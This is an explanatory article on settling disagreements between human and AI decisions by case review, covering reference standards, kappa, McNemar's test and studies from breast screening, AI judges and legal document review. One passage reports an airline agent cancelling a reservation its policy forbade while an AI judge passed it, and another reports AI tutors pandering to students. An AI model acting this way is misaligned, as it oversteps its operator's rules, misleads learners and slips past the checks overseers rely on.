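# Resolving disagreements between human and AI decisions by case review, and whether human judgement is a reliable baseline

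## Agreement, accuracy and reference standards

Case review evaluates an automated system by having a reviewer examine individual cases where the system and a person gave different answers, and decide which answer was correct. Breast screening programmes call this arbitration; other fields call it adjudication. It takes less work to treat the human answers as correct and count every disagreement as a mistake by the system, which is reasonable when people almost never err at the task. When they do err, this method counts some of their mistakes against the system. That distorts the evaluation more for a better system, because human mistakes account for a larger share of its disagreements with people.

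Suppose a radiologist reads a mammogram (a breast X-ray) as normal and a model marks it as suspicious. If the model is right, the clinic should recall the woman for further tests. One of the readings must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. A second radiologist could read the image, but that would add only another opinion, though perhaps a better one. A biopsy would nearly settle the question, but clinics take biopsies only from women they have recalled, and the two readings disagree about whether to recall her. Without a biopsy, the clinic can only wait and see whether she turns out to have cancer.

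Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, studied old mammograms from 45,602 women at two British screening centres, for whom any cancer diagnosis within 39 months was already known. An AI tool from Google replaced the second of two human readers, and pairs of accredited readers arbitrated. One centre sent only disagreements to arbitration, while the other sent every case that either reader wanted to recall. The follow-up showed errors by both the tool and the arbitrators. The tool had recalled 3,124 cases that stayed free of cancer, and the arbitrators correctly overruled it on 2,307 of them. They also overruled it on 93 women who did have cancer, of whom 13 were diagnosed after the same screen, 28 between screens and 52 at the next round.

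Even 39 months of follow-up does not fully settle whether the tool or the radiologist was right. The researchers knew the position of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of those the tool had not marked the right place. If results are counted by woman, these cases are credited to the tool, though a radiologist who saw nothing at the marked spot had good reason to overrule it.

Agreement compares one set of answers with another, and anyone with both sets can calculate it. Accuracy compares a set of answers with the truth, or with the best available stand-in for it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic tests, and its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) warns that "Two tests could agree and both be wrong". It also explains that a new test better than the old one will agree poorly with it, as a bad new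 test would, and that no statistical analysis of the two sets of results can distinguish the two cases.

FDA therefore asks manufacturers to use different terms when they compare a test with something less than a proper reference standard. They report "positive percent agreement" instead of "sensitivity"; the calculation is the same, but the claim is weaker. Laboratories still follow this rule. *Rapid PCR-based diagnosis of superficial mycoses with ROC-optimized cutoffs*, an evaluation of a genetic test for fungal skin infections, relabels its results this way because its standard of comparison was imperfect.

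### Three roles for a human decision

A study can use human decisions as the reference standard for scoring a model, as the performance to compare the model against, or as the way to settle disagreements. Much of the confusion about whether a model "beats" people comes from mixing up these uses.

Statisticians call the answer key the reference standard. It is the set of answers that the evaluator treats as correct when scoring someone. FDA defines it as the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present, and adds that it must not take into account the result of the test under evaluation. A gold standard is a reference standard that people assume has no errors, or so few that they can be ignored, which is a stronger claim than "best available". People often use the two terms interchangeably, and the HTA Glossary's *reference standard* entry lists "gold standard" as a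 synonym. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* argues that no test is perfect, and that ignoring the reference standard's errors can push a new test's estimated accuracy up or down.

The labels used as a reference standard can be very inaccurate. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI for finding inflammation at the root of a tooth, mentions a label with a sensitivity of 0.27 against histopathology, which means it catches about a quarter of the disease visible in tissue under a microscope. The review also points out that reporting guidelines in this field require researchers to describe their reference standard, but not to say whether it is independent of the test. A study can therefore meet the guidelines in full while using a poor reference standard.

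When several people label the same case differently, researchers have to combine their answers into a single label. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) compared ways of doing this for diabetic eye disease. Researchers usually accept that having graders adjudicate until they all agree gives the best reference standard, but Krause and colleagues noted that hardly anyone had examined how much the choice of method matters.

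A human baseline is the measured performance of people on a task. When people and an AI are both scored against a separate reference standard, the comparison doesn't assume that the people were right, and the AI can do better than they did. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google tool on mammograms from 115,973 women and scored it and the first human reader against the same 39-month outcomes. The tool found 54.1% of the cancers and the human reader found 43.7%, but the tool also recalled somewhat more women (6.5%, against 5.5% for the human reader).

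A human baseline depends on who took part and under what conditions. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, developers should state how many people they tested, their qualifications and the resources they could use. An audit in *HumanVQA* (2026) covered 101 benchmarks for models that answer questions about images. Of these, 49 had a human baseline, and only one of the 49 gave a time limit for participants.

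The judge, or reviewer, is the third party who decides a disputed case. In the study by Warren and colleagues, pairs of arbitrators had this role. Their review was not blinded, so they could see which opinion came from the tool and which from the human reader.

Using the same people's decisions both as the comparator for an AI system and to help set the reference standard can bias the comparison. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues, 2023) compared a commercial AI system with the first-reading radiologists on 249,402 Danish screenings. The reference standard came from cancer registries, but 1,475 of its 2,033 cancers had been found because radiologists had recalled the woman and the clinic had then found the tumour. The other 558 were interval cancers, which were found after a screening that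 had ended without a diagnosis.

| Cancers in the answer key | Number | First reader found | AI found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected through screening | 1,475 | 84.9% | 79.1% |
| Interval cancers | 558 | 7.0% | 22.6% |
| All | 2,033 | 63.5% | 63.6% |

The AI and the radiologists tie in the bottom row because the researchers set the system's threshold to match the radiologists' overall sensitivity. In the rows above, the radiologists look better if only screen-detected cancers are scored, and the AI looks three times as good if only interval cancers are. Kühl and colleagues acknowledge that their reference standard is correlated with the radiologists' own readings. A woman flagged only by the AI got no further tests, so her cancer would count only if it was found some other way within two years. Some of the same radiologists also served as arbitrators, and could do so for mammograms they had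 already read.

In the British data from Warren and colleagues, the two human readers had between them found 100% of the screen-detected cancers before arbitration. The definition almost guarantees this result, because a cancer counts as screen-detected only if the screening readers sent the woman for tests. The choice of reference standard can also raise an AI tool's measured accuracy. When Kelly and colleagues excluded the later cancers and counted only the screen-detected ones, the same tool's sensitivity rose from 54.1% to 91.3%.

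A reference standard can even include the answers of the system being tested. In *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025) criticise a study of AI for dog and cat X-rays that took as the truth the majority opinion of the radiologists in the comparison and the AI itself. They rightly call this circular. They also note that 84% of the findings in that study were normal, so a program that always answered "normal" would have scored 84%.

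### Sensitivity, precision and kappa

That last figure is why evaluators rarely rely on the percentage of correct answers alone. An invented example in FDA's guidance illustrates the usual measures. Of 220 people, 51 have the condition according to the reference standard. A new test is positive for 45 people, 44 of whom are among those 51.

Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of actual positives that the test finds (44 out of 51, or 86.3%). Precision is the share of positive calls that are correct (44 out of 45, or 97.8%). The program that always answers "normal" has a sensitivity of zero, no matter how many of its answers are correct. Medical studies usually pair sensitivity with specificity, the share of people without the condition whom the test correctly clears (168 out of 169 here).

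Without the reference standard, the new test can only be compared with an older, imperfect one. The older test is positive for 44 people, and the new test is also positive for 40 of them. This 90.9% looks like the new test's sensitivity but is higher than the real figure, because the older test misses many of the same patients as the new one. Those patients are not among the 44, so they do not lower the percentage. The two tests agree on 211 of the 220 people, but both are wrong about 7 of those 211.

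Kappa is a measure of agreement that subtracts what chance alone would produce. Its formula is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In FDA's example, the two tests agree on 211 of 220 people, an observed agreement of 95.9%. The new test is positive for 45 people and the older one for 44. If each test's positives were distributed at random, both would be positive for about 4.1% of people and both negative for about 63.6%, a chance agreement of 67.7%. Kappa is then (0.959 − 0.677) ÷ (1 − 0.677), or about 0.87. The fungal study classes kappa above 0.75 as excellent agreement, so these two tests qualify. The seven errors they share do not lower kappa, because they count as agreements.

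The FDA advises against reporting any single measure of overall agreement, including kappa, on its own. In its example, two tests each agree with a comparator on 96.5% of 572 people, but one matches 67.8% of the comparator's positives and the other matches 97.6%.

### A running example of 1,000 cases

Suppose a person and a model each answer the same 1,000 yes/no questions. The person is right on 85% of them and the model on 90%, and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. Both are then right on 0.85 × 0.90 × 1,000 = 765 questions. The same method gives 85 questions that only the person gets right, 135 that only the model gets right, and 15 that both get wrong.

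| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human right | 765 | 85 | 850 |
| Human wrong | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

When there are only two possible answers, the person and the model give the same answer whenever both are wrong. They therefore agree on 780 of the 1,000 cases, including 765 that both get right and 15 that both get wrong. They disagree on the other 220, of which the model gets 135 right and the person 85. An evaluator who used the person's answers as the answer key would report that the model is 78% accurate, although its true accuracy is 90%.

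In practice, an evaluator knows only that the model and the person agreed on 780 cases and disagreed on 220, not the full breakdown in this invented table. Case review tries to find out who was right in the 220 disputed cases. In this example, the model was right in 135 and the person in 85. A review limited to disputed cases misses the 15 agreed cases in which both were wrong.

Kappa would not help to fill in the missing cells. If "yes" is the right answer to half of the questions and both parties err equally often in each direction, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.56. Kappa stays the same if the person and the model swap places, so it cannot show which is more accurate. It also depends on the mix of questions. If "yes" is right for only 100 of the 1,000 and the error rates stay the same, the two still agree on 780 cases, but chance agreement rises to about 68% and kappa falls to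 0.31. On the fungal study's scale, that lowers the agreement from "moderate to substantial" to "poor to fair".

*Metagenomic features of bioburden serve as outcome indicators in combat extremity wounds*, which compared two ways of detecting bacteria in soldiers' wounds, gives this sensitivity to prevalence as one reason to prefer plain percentages. But percentages can also change with prevalence. When the FDA quadruples the number of healthy people in its example and keeps both tests the same, positive percent agreement drops from 90.9% to 76.8%.

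The table assumes that every case has a correct answer and that errors are independent. The first assumption is plausible for "does this woman have cancer?" but much less so for "is this comment offensive?". The second often fails because real errors tend to fall on the same hard cases, so *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* models reference standards with correlated errors as well as independent ones. In FDA's example, the new test makes 8 errors and the older test makes 15, and 7 of these errors are shared. If the errors were independent, the expected number of shared errors would be about 0.5.

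## How reviewing the disputed cases shows who was right

In the running example, a case review would find that the model was right in 135 disputes and the person in 85. These counts are enough to work out whether the model or the person is more accurate, and by how much, without checking the 780 questions on which they agreed.

### The procedure

The person and the model first answer every case separately, and the evaluator stores both sets of answers before comparing them. If either had access to the other's answers, it might copy a mistake, and there would be no disagreement to review.

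The human and the AI should also grade on the same scale. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared human grades for proofs with those of AI judges, which are language models used as graders. The AI judges passed 45 proofs that had failed under the human grades. The human grade for 32 of these was a 4 or a 5, but the AI judges could award only 0, 1, 6 or 7. An AI judge that found a proof mostly right but with a gap had to round to 1 or 6, and a 6 was a pass. Many of these disputes came from the difference in scales, so they show little about who grades better.

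The evaluator then selects every case where the two answers differ and removes anything that shows who gave which answer. In *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking the claims that peer reviewers make about papers, two language models labelled each claim and a person settled their disagreements. The person saw the claim, the source material and both labels. The models' names were hidden, and the order of the labels was randomised for each record. With a fixed order, a reviewer could soon work out which label came from which model.

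Blinding reviewers by leaving information out of their materials is safer than asking them to ignore it. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of factual errors by a language model, an outside annotator compared answers from two versions of an experiment, using a form that left out which version each answer came from.

Many reviews skip this step. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy of a clinically deployed AI algorithm* tested software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Two doctors reviewed the scans on which the software and the radiologist's report disagreed, and they could see both the report and the software's output. If they trusted colleagues more than software, or the other way round, their verdicts would partly reflect that trust. Often readers can't tell whether a review was blinded. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis*, a critique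 of studies of a blood test for infection in newborns, found that only 2 of 18 reports gave any information about blinding.

The reviewer also needs evidence about each case and a written rule for what counts as correct. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes an AI agent that handles requests for an airline. A customer asks to cancel a reservation, and the agent cancels it even though the airline's policy forbids it. An AI judge reads the transcript, which ends politely, and passes the agent, but an automatic comparison with the correct final state of the database fails it. The log of database changes settles the dispute because it shows a change that the written policy forbids. Im had two annotators label 120 episodes using definitions that did not depend on any evaluator's output. They confirmed 11 such forbidden changes, and the AI judge had passed at least 10 of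 them.

Without a written rule, a dispute can stay open however good the evidence is. Some disagreements over mathematical proofs were about whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it, which reviewers cannot settle by rereading the proof.

For each case the reviewer then chooses one of five verdicts: the human was right, the model was right, both answers are defensible, neither is right, or the evidence does not decide it. A reviewer who must always name a winner will pick one almost at random in the last three situations. These situations are common enough to matter. In *Peerify*, the person settling disputes between two models sided with one in about 49% of cases and the other in about 41%, and rejected both labels in the remaining 10%.

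The reviewer should also get a random sample of cases on which the two parties agreed, mixed in with the disputed ones as a control, because both parties can make the same mistake. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) used two AI judges to detect AI tutors that pandered to students instead of correcting them. The authors reviewed all 530 cases on which the judges disagreed and a random 100 on which they agreed. In 10 of those 100, both judges had passed an answer that the authors considered sycophantic.

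Finally, the evaluator counts the verdicts. The comparison uses only the cases that either the human or the model won, but the evaluator should report the others too. If half of the disputes are undecidable, the two sides may differ less in skill than in how they read an unclear question.

### Why the disputed cases are enough

Each side's score is the number of cases that both got right plus the number that it alone got right. In the running example, the person's score is 765 + 85 = 850 and the model's is 765 + 135 = 900. Subtracting one from the other removes the 765:

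accuracy difference = (135 − 85) ÷ 1,000 = 5 percentage points

The 15 cases that both got wrong add nothing to either score, so they drop out as well. When there are more than two possible answers, the person and the model can also give different wrong answers. The reviewer then decides that neither is right, and those cases drop out for the same reason.

This calculation shows that the model is more accurate than the person, but not how accurate either is, because an evaluator who has reviewed only the disputes doesn't know how many of the 780 agreed answers are correct. If all of them are, the model's accuracy is 91.5% and the person's is 86.5%. If none of them are, the figures are 13.5% and 8.5%. The gap is 5 points either way.

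Here the reviewer examines 220 cases instead of 1,000. That reduction matters a lot when checks are burdensome, as in medicine, where a check may mean an invasive procedure. *Comparative accuracy*, an article on assessing new medical tests against existing ones, notes that researchers who give both tests to the same patients do not always need to verify every result.

The shortcut requires reviewing all the disputes or a random sample of them. A hospital that reviews only the scans its software flagged and its radiologist cleared will find some of the radiologist's misses but none of the software's.

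### McNemar's test

A split of 135 to 85 could in principle be luck. The usual way to check is a test that Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. It starts from the assumption that the two sides are equally accurate, in which case each dispute is as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. In 220 tosses, one would expect 110 heads, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from that number) of about 7.4. The model's 135 wins are 25 more than expected, or about 3.4 standard deviations. McNemar's formula gives the square of that figure:

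(135 − 85)² ÷ (135 + 85) = 2,500 ÷ 220 ≈ 11.4

If the two sides were equally accurate, chance would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and a value of 11.4 or more less than 0.1% of the time. So the model's lead is very unlikely to be luck.

The formula doesn't use the 780 agreed cases. In the words of the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), "Only the numbers of discordant pairs matter". The strength of the evidence is therefore separate from the size of the gap. If the same 220 disputes had come from 100,000 cases, the result would still be 11.4, but the model would be better by only a twentieth of a percentage point.

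One could also compare the two accuracy percentages directly, as if the person and the model had answered different sets of questions. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends McNemar's test instead, citing earlier work by Dietterich. The choice makes almost no difference in the running example because the errors are independent, but real errors tend to overlap. Suppose the person still gets 850 right and the model 900, but they share 90 errors instead of 15. That leaves only 70 disputes, with the model right in 60 and the person in 10. The accuracy gap is still 5 points, but McNemar's formula now gives 2,500 ÷ 70, or about 35.7. The direct comparison gives the same result as before because it doesn't account for the overlap.

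When there are few disputes, statisticians calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly instead of using the formula. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 problems. A new method solves 8 that the old one got wrong and fails on 1 that the old one got right, so its accuracy is 35 points higher. Nine fair tosses split at least as unevenly as 8 to 1 20 times in 512, or 3.9% of the time, so the 35-point gain only just passes the usual 5% threshold.

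McNemar's test accounts only for chance variation. It treats every verdict as correct, so a biased reviewer can produce a result that is highly significant but wrong.

### Missed positives and false alarms

When the cases are medical scans, the 5-point gap combines two kinds of mistake with very different costs. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 people in the running example have a disease, and that the 220 disputes divide like this:

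| | Only model right | Only human right | McNemar's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease present (100 people) | 5 | 25 | 13.3 |
| Disease absent (900 people) | 130 | 60 | 25.8 |
| All | 135 | 85 | 11.4 |

The model is more accurate overall only because it raises 70 fewer false alarms than the human, but it misses 20 more sick people. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance. An evaluator who reported only the bottom row would recommend a model whose sensitivity is 20 points lower than the human's.

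Whether 70 fewer false alarms are worth 20 missed patients depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which a significance test can't measure. In the study by Warren and colleagues, the British arbitrators were nearly always right when they overruled the AI tool, but every time they were wrong, the woman had cancer.

The lung-clot study correctly ran McNemar's test on sensitivity and specificity separately. To express the differences as percentages, an evaluator also needs to know how many people have the disease, including any among the agreed cases. Reviewing only the disputes shows that the human found 20 more patients than the AI, but the evaluator needs the total of 100 patients with the disease to convert that into a 20-point difference in sensitivity.

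### Fair and unfair umpires

All of these calculations assume that the reviewer has some way of finding out who was right. Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks (2008), in *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, considered what to do when a new medical test may be better than the existing gold standard and nobody has a perfect test to judge between them. They proposed three principles:

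1. Look at the cases on which the two tests disagree.
2. Settle those disagreements with a fair umpire, which need not be perfect.
3. Accept later consequences as umpires, such as how the illness develops or whether treatment works, along with known causes of the disease and the results of other tests.

A fair umpire must be able to tell diseased from healthy people to some degree, and it must not favour either test. If it errs equally often whichever test is right, the gap between the tests will look smaller, but the better test will still come out ahead on average. Errors that mostly favour one test can put the worse test ahead.

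Latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made the person ill, is a good example. For nearly a century doctors could look for it only with a skin test. Then blood tests became available, and they sometimes gave a different result. No third test was accurate enough to show which was right. But tuberculosis spreads from person to person, so people who have had more contact with an infectious patient are more likely to have caught it. If people with a positive blood test and a negative skin test have had more contact than people with the opposite results, that is evidence that the blood test is more accurate.

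Exposure to tuberculosis is a poor guide to whether a particular person is infected, since many exposed people never become infected, but it doesn't favour either test. *T-cell assays for the diagnosis of latent tuberculosis infection* (Pai, Dheda and colleagues, 2007) reported that in countries with little tuberculosis, the blood tests matched measures of exposure better than the skin test did. The blood tests also reacted less often to an earlier BCG vaccination, which can make the skin test positive in uninfected people.

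The other possibility is to wait and see who becomes ill. The NHS summary *Prognostic value of interferon release assays and tuberculin skin test in predicting the development of active tuberculosis* describes a British study that did this. Migrants and people who had been in contact with a patient took two blood tests and the skin test, and the researchers compared how well each predicted active disease. It was essential that none of the participants was receiving preventive treatment. If doctors had treated everyone with a positive blood test, fewer of those people would have become ill, and the test would have seemed worse at predicting disease than it was.

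Tests for stomach infections show why an older method may be an unfair standard for judging a newer one. Newer laboratory panels look for the genetic material of many microbes at once. Standard methods include growing bacteria in a dish and looking for parasites under a microscope. Freeman, Tsertsvadze and colleagues (2017) combined ten studies of these panels in *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens*. The most widely studied panel detected 93% of the infections that the standard methods found, but the standard methods detected only 68% of what the panel found. The extra positives could be real infections that the older methods missed, or traces of microbes that were doing no harm.

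Four of the ten studies tried to settle the disagreements, and all four used PCR, a technique for detecting tiny amounts of DNA. The panels work in much the same way. PCR can pick up DNA from dead microbes, so if a panel has reacted to harmless remains, a PCR test will probably react to them too, and the study will count the panel's result as correct. Freeman and colleagues judged that the PCR tests were not independent enough of the panels, and reported only how far the methods agreed.

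Evaluations of AI sometimes even let one party to a disagreement help decide who was right. *Digital Pathology with AI for Cervical Biopsies* compared the original pathologist's diagnoses with the consensus of a second pathologist and the AI system under study. The paper acknowledges that this consensus is not an independent gold standard. A laboratory stain for the protein p16 could have been a fairer way to judge the disputed biopsies, but the samples were anonymous and the protocol did not allow further testing.

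*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) had two people review cases in which two language models disagreed with a benchmark's labels about whether a text contained made-up claims. If the reviewers could not reach a consensus, a vote among both reviewers, both models and the original label decided the case. If the models agreed with each other against the label and the reviewers were split, the models' answer would win by three votes to two, with two of the three votes coming from the models themselves.

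A reviewer that may be biased can still be informative if it rules against the side it might be expected to favour. In the study of mathematical proofs, a stronger language model, GPT-5.5, graded disputed proofs without seeing the earlier grades. It agreed with the human grader on 15 of the 25 proofs that the AI judges had passed and the human had failed, although a language model might be expected to side with other language models.

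Medicine still has no formal rules for establishing a new reference standard. White, Langendam and colleagues (2026), in *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests*, screened 5,396 studies for methods of doing so, found 13 that were relevant, and concluded that formal guidance is still needed.

### A review of two AI judges

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case review in enough detail to follow from start to finish. The review compares two AI judges, so neither side of the dispute is human, and it also tests the labels of the benchmarks they judged. One judge is JEV, a service that returns a verdict and probabilities without written reasoning. The other is GPT-6 Astra, which costs about 277 times as much to use.

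The judges worked on three benchmarks. In JudgeBench and RewardBench, a judge picks the better of two responses to a question. JudgeBench's questions mostly have objectively correct answers, in subjects such as mathematics and coding. In HaluEval, the judge decides whether the supplied evidence supports an answer. According to JudgeBench's labels, JEV was right 78.6% of the time and GPT-6 93.1%. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether such gaps came from the judges' mistakes or from faulty labels.

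Li and colleagues reviewed 183 items from a subset of 990: all 108 on which the judges disagreed, all 55 on which the judges agreed with each other but not with the label, and 20 controls on which both judges matched the label. A member of the research team reviewed them without seeing the labels, the judges' verdicts or which group an item belonged to. The two responses to each question were renamed and shuffled. The reviewer could look things up and run code, but could not ask a language model for help. For a pair of responses, the reviewer could choose the first, the second, both acceptable, neither acceptable, or cannot determine. Li and colleagues counted the last three as indecisive.

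| | JudgeBench | RewardBench | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items in the subset | 350 | 400 | 240 |
| Disputes between the judges | 69 | 29 | 10 |
| Decided for GPT-6 | 57 | 17 | 8 |
| Decided for JEV | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Indecisive | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-6's lead, by the labels | 14.6 points | 1.3 points | −0.8 points |
| GPT-6's lead, by the review | 16.0 points | 3.0 points | 2.5 points |

The last row uses the same calculation as the running example. For JudgeBench it is (57 − 1) ÷ 350, with the items on which the judges agreed counted as zero. McNemar's formula gives about 54 there, so GPT-6's lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. Even if JEV had won all 11 indecisive disputes, GPT-6 would still be ahead by almost 13 points.

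The other two results are weaker. On RewardBench, a split of 17 to 5 is unlikely to be luck, but if JEV had won the seven indecisive disputes, the score would be 17 to 12, which could easily be luck. HaluEval had only ten disputes, which split 8 to 2. Li and colleagues give a 95% interval for GPT-6's lead that excludes zero, but ten fair coin tosses produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time, so more cases are needed to confirm this result.

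HaluEval's labels fared worst in the review. Both judges had contradicted the label on 26 of the 240 items, and the reviewers sided with the judges on 24. In 23 of those, the answer was labelled made-up although the evidence supported it. Correcting the labels raises JEV's accuracy from 87.5% to 95.8% and GPT-6's from 86.7% to 98.3%, which puts GPT-6 ahead. JEV had won nine of its disputes with GPT-6 according to JudgeBench's labels, but the reviewers found seven of those indecisive.

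Of the 183 final verdicts, 36 were indecisive, or about one in five. The reviewers confirmed the label on 18 of the 20 controls and could not decide the other two. It is reassuring that they overturned none, but the sample is small. If one in seven such labels were wrong, a sample of 20 would still have about a 5% chance of containing no wrong ones.

The reviewing is the weakest part of the study. A second person was supposed to review all the items, but a language model, Claude Fable 5.1, did so instead. An author who had already seen the overall results then decided the 39 items on which the model and the first reviewer disagreed. They had agreed on 93% of the HaluEval items and 84% of the JudgeBench items, but only 58% of the RewardBench items, which is another reason to be cautious about the RewardBench result. The JudgeBench result could hold despite many reviewer errors, since the two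 judges would tie only if 28 of the 57 verdicts for GPT-6 should have gone to JEV. The reviewers also could not see which judge had picked which response.

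## Whether a disagreement is an error or a difference of opinion

In the review of the two AI judges, about one verdict in five was indecisive, and such cases are a problem for case review in general. When a person and a model answer a question differently, one of them may have made a mistake, or the question may have no single right answer and both replies may be reasonable. Counting the verdicts measures accuracy if most disagreements are mistakes, because a reviewer can find out who was right. If most are differences of opinion, the reviewer only adds another opinion, and the count shows who thinks more like the reviewer.

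Much of the evidence comes from lawsuits. In US civil litigation, each side can require the other to hand over documents on a given subject. Lawyers call the documents covered by a request "responsive", and someone has to find them among possibly hundreds of thousands of emails.

### What agreement rates leave open

In *Faster, better, cheaper legal document review, pipe dream or reality?*, Barnett and Godjevac describe a company that had seven teams of lawyers review the same 12,130 document families (a family is an email with its attachments). Five teams came from review firms that wanted the company's business, and two came from law firms whose answers the company hoped to use as a standard. The share of families that a team called responsive ranged from 23% to 54%. Pairs of teams agreed on an average of 75% of families, but all seven teams agreed on only 43%. The company concluded that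 neither law firm's answers were accurate enough to be a gold standard, and it could not pick a winner.

An agreement rate of 75% could come from either errors or differences of opinion. Suppose every family has a right answer and each team finds it 85% of the time, with independent errors. Two teams are then both right on about 72% of families and both wrong on about 2%, so they agree on roughly 75%. Now suppose half the families are so clear that nobody gets them wrong, and the other half have no right answer, so each team in effect tosses a coin. Two teams then agree on all the clear families and half of the rest, which is also 75%.

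Seven teams provide more information than two. If each team had an independent 15% chance of getting any family wrong, the teams would split four to three on about 7% of families. They actually split that way on 19%, so some families must have been harder than others, though there could still be a right answer for the harder ones.

People and models don't necessarily disagree more about matters of opinion than about matters of fact. In *Peerify*, the two language models that labelled peer reviewers' claims disagreed on 41% of the objective claims and 38% of the subjective ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. According to the paper, models can disagree on an objective claim, such as that a comparison is missing, because it may depend on one fact in a long manuscript. When a claim was vague, both models tended to choose a noncommittal label.

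### The Tall T's game

Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, used a game to show that people can disagree widely about a plain fact. They showed eleven people 25 drawings of the letter T and asked which were taller than they were wide. The players, including Grossman, were well-known lawyers and judges who work with electronic evidence, plus a professor. They were not allowed to use a ruler, which would have settled every case because the height and width of each T differed by more than 5%.

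The eleven players gave nine different sets of answers, and their accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%. On average, two players agreed on 67% of the T's, somewhat less than the legal teams did on documents. Someone who saw only the agreement rates might have concluded that tallness is a matter of opinion, even though each answer was either right or wrong.

Agreement was also a poor guide to accuracy. Two players agreed on all 25 T's because neither thought any was taller than wide, so they both missed the nine that were. The least accurate player found all nine but wrongly added 13 others. Even a majority vote of the eleven players would have missed three of the nine, including one that only three players recognised.

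The game shows that widespread disagreement doesn't rule out a right answer. Grossman and Cormack needed real documents to show that questions about documents have right answers, and they don't claim that the game shows this.

### The TREC 2009 appeals

They took their documents from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual event at which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology compares search methods. In 2009 its legal track used emails from the collapsed energy company Enron and seven invented requests for documents. Law students and professional reviewers coded about 7,000 documents per request as responsive or non-responsive. Teams that had searched the collection using software then saw these codings and could appeal any of them. A senior lawyer called the topic authority, who had written the guidelines for the request, decided the appeals.

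The teams appealed about 6% of the codings and won 89% of their appeals. As a result, the topic authorities overturned 28.8% of the "responsive" codings (1,552 documents) and 2.6% of the "non-responsive" ones (1,100 documents). Both percentages are out of all codings, including those nobody appealed, and they differ more than the counts because the reviewers had coded far more documents as non-responsive. The overturn rate also varied greatly by request. For "responsive" codings, it was 60% for a request about a type of commodity deal but only 2.5% for one about fantasy football.

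Grossman and Cormack then examined about 620 of the overturned codings, taking up to 50 that were overturned in each direction for each request. One of them read each document and judged it clearly responsive, clearly non-responsive or arguable. One request was for documents about destroying evidence. An email that used "rip it to shreds" figuratively was clearly non-responsive. An email about deleting spare copies of credit approval lists was arguable, because it was unclear whether deleting a duplicate counts as destruction.

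They had expected most of the documents to be arguable, but only about 5% were. They thought the topic authority was clearly right in nearly 90% of cases and clearly wrong in about another 5%. They concluded that human error caused most of the disagreement, and that a senior lawyer's rulings on disputed documents can produce a reasonable gold standard.

### How far this evidence goes

The main weakness of the study is that Grossman and Cormack themselves decided what was arguable. They acknowledge that neither was independent of the exercise. Grossman had been the topic authority for the request about destroying evidence, and Cormack's team at the University of Waterloo had filed appeals on other requests. They did publish the documents so that others could check their judgements.

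Cormack also reviewed 100 of Grossman's rulings, and found one clearly wrong and nine arguable. Grossman then judged those ten documents again without seeing the earlier decisions. She repeated five of her rulings, reversed three and called two documents arguable. Only one document was called arguable by both her and Cormack. These were the ten most doubtful rulings out of 100, so the results are little evidence of her reliability in general. But they show that the line between "clear" and "arguable" is partly a matter of opinion.

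The sample probably also contained too few arguable documents. It included only successful appeals, leaving out the 11% that failed and the disputes that teams never appealed. Teams had more reason to appeal when a reviewer had made an obvious mistake than when the document was arguable.

A written rule can also turn a difference of opinion into an error. In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) examined 211 responsive documents that professional reviewers had missed for the requests about destroying evidence and about football. They classed 65% as errors under any reasonable reading, such as the rejection of an email whose sender wrote "I'll be shredding 'till 11am". Another 31% were errors only under the topic authority's guidelines, and 4% were arguable.

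An example from the 31% is an automatic message telling an employee to delete some items because a mailbox was almost full. The topic authority counted such messages as about the destruction of documents. A reviewer who left them out had broken the rule, but another senior lawyer could sensibly have written the opposite rule. In a lawsuit someone has to make that choice, and the reviewers should follow it. These cases show that reviewers departed from the rule, but they are weaker evidence that the question had a right answer before anyone wrote the rule.

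Barnett and Godjevac favour the other explanation, that documents are relevant to varying degrees and a yes/no question forces each reviewer to draw a line somewhere. Their figures allow a rough test of this. One team called 37% of the families responsive and another called 40%. If the two teams had ranked the documents in the same order and differed only in where they drew the line, they would have chosen nearly the same ones and disagreed on about 3%, but they disagreed on 26%.

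Part of that gap may have come from disagreement within the teams. Each had 6 to 17 lawyers, who could have judged borderline documents differently. But a team that treats similar documents differently depending on who opens them has a quality problem, even if each decision is defensible.

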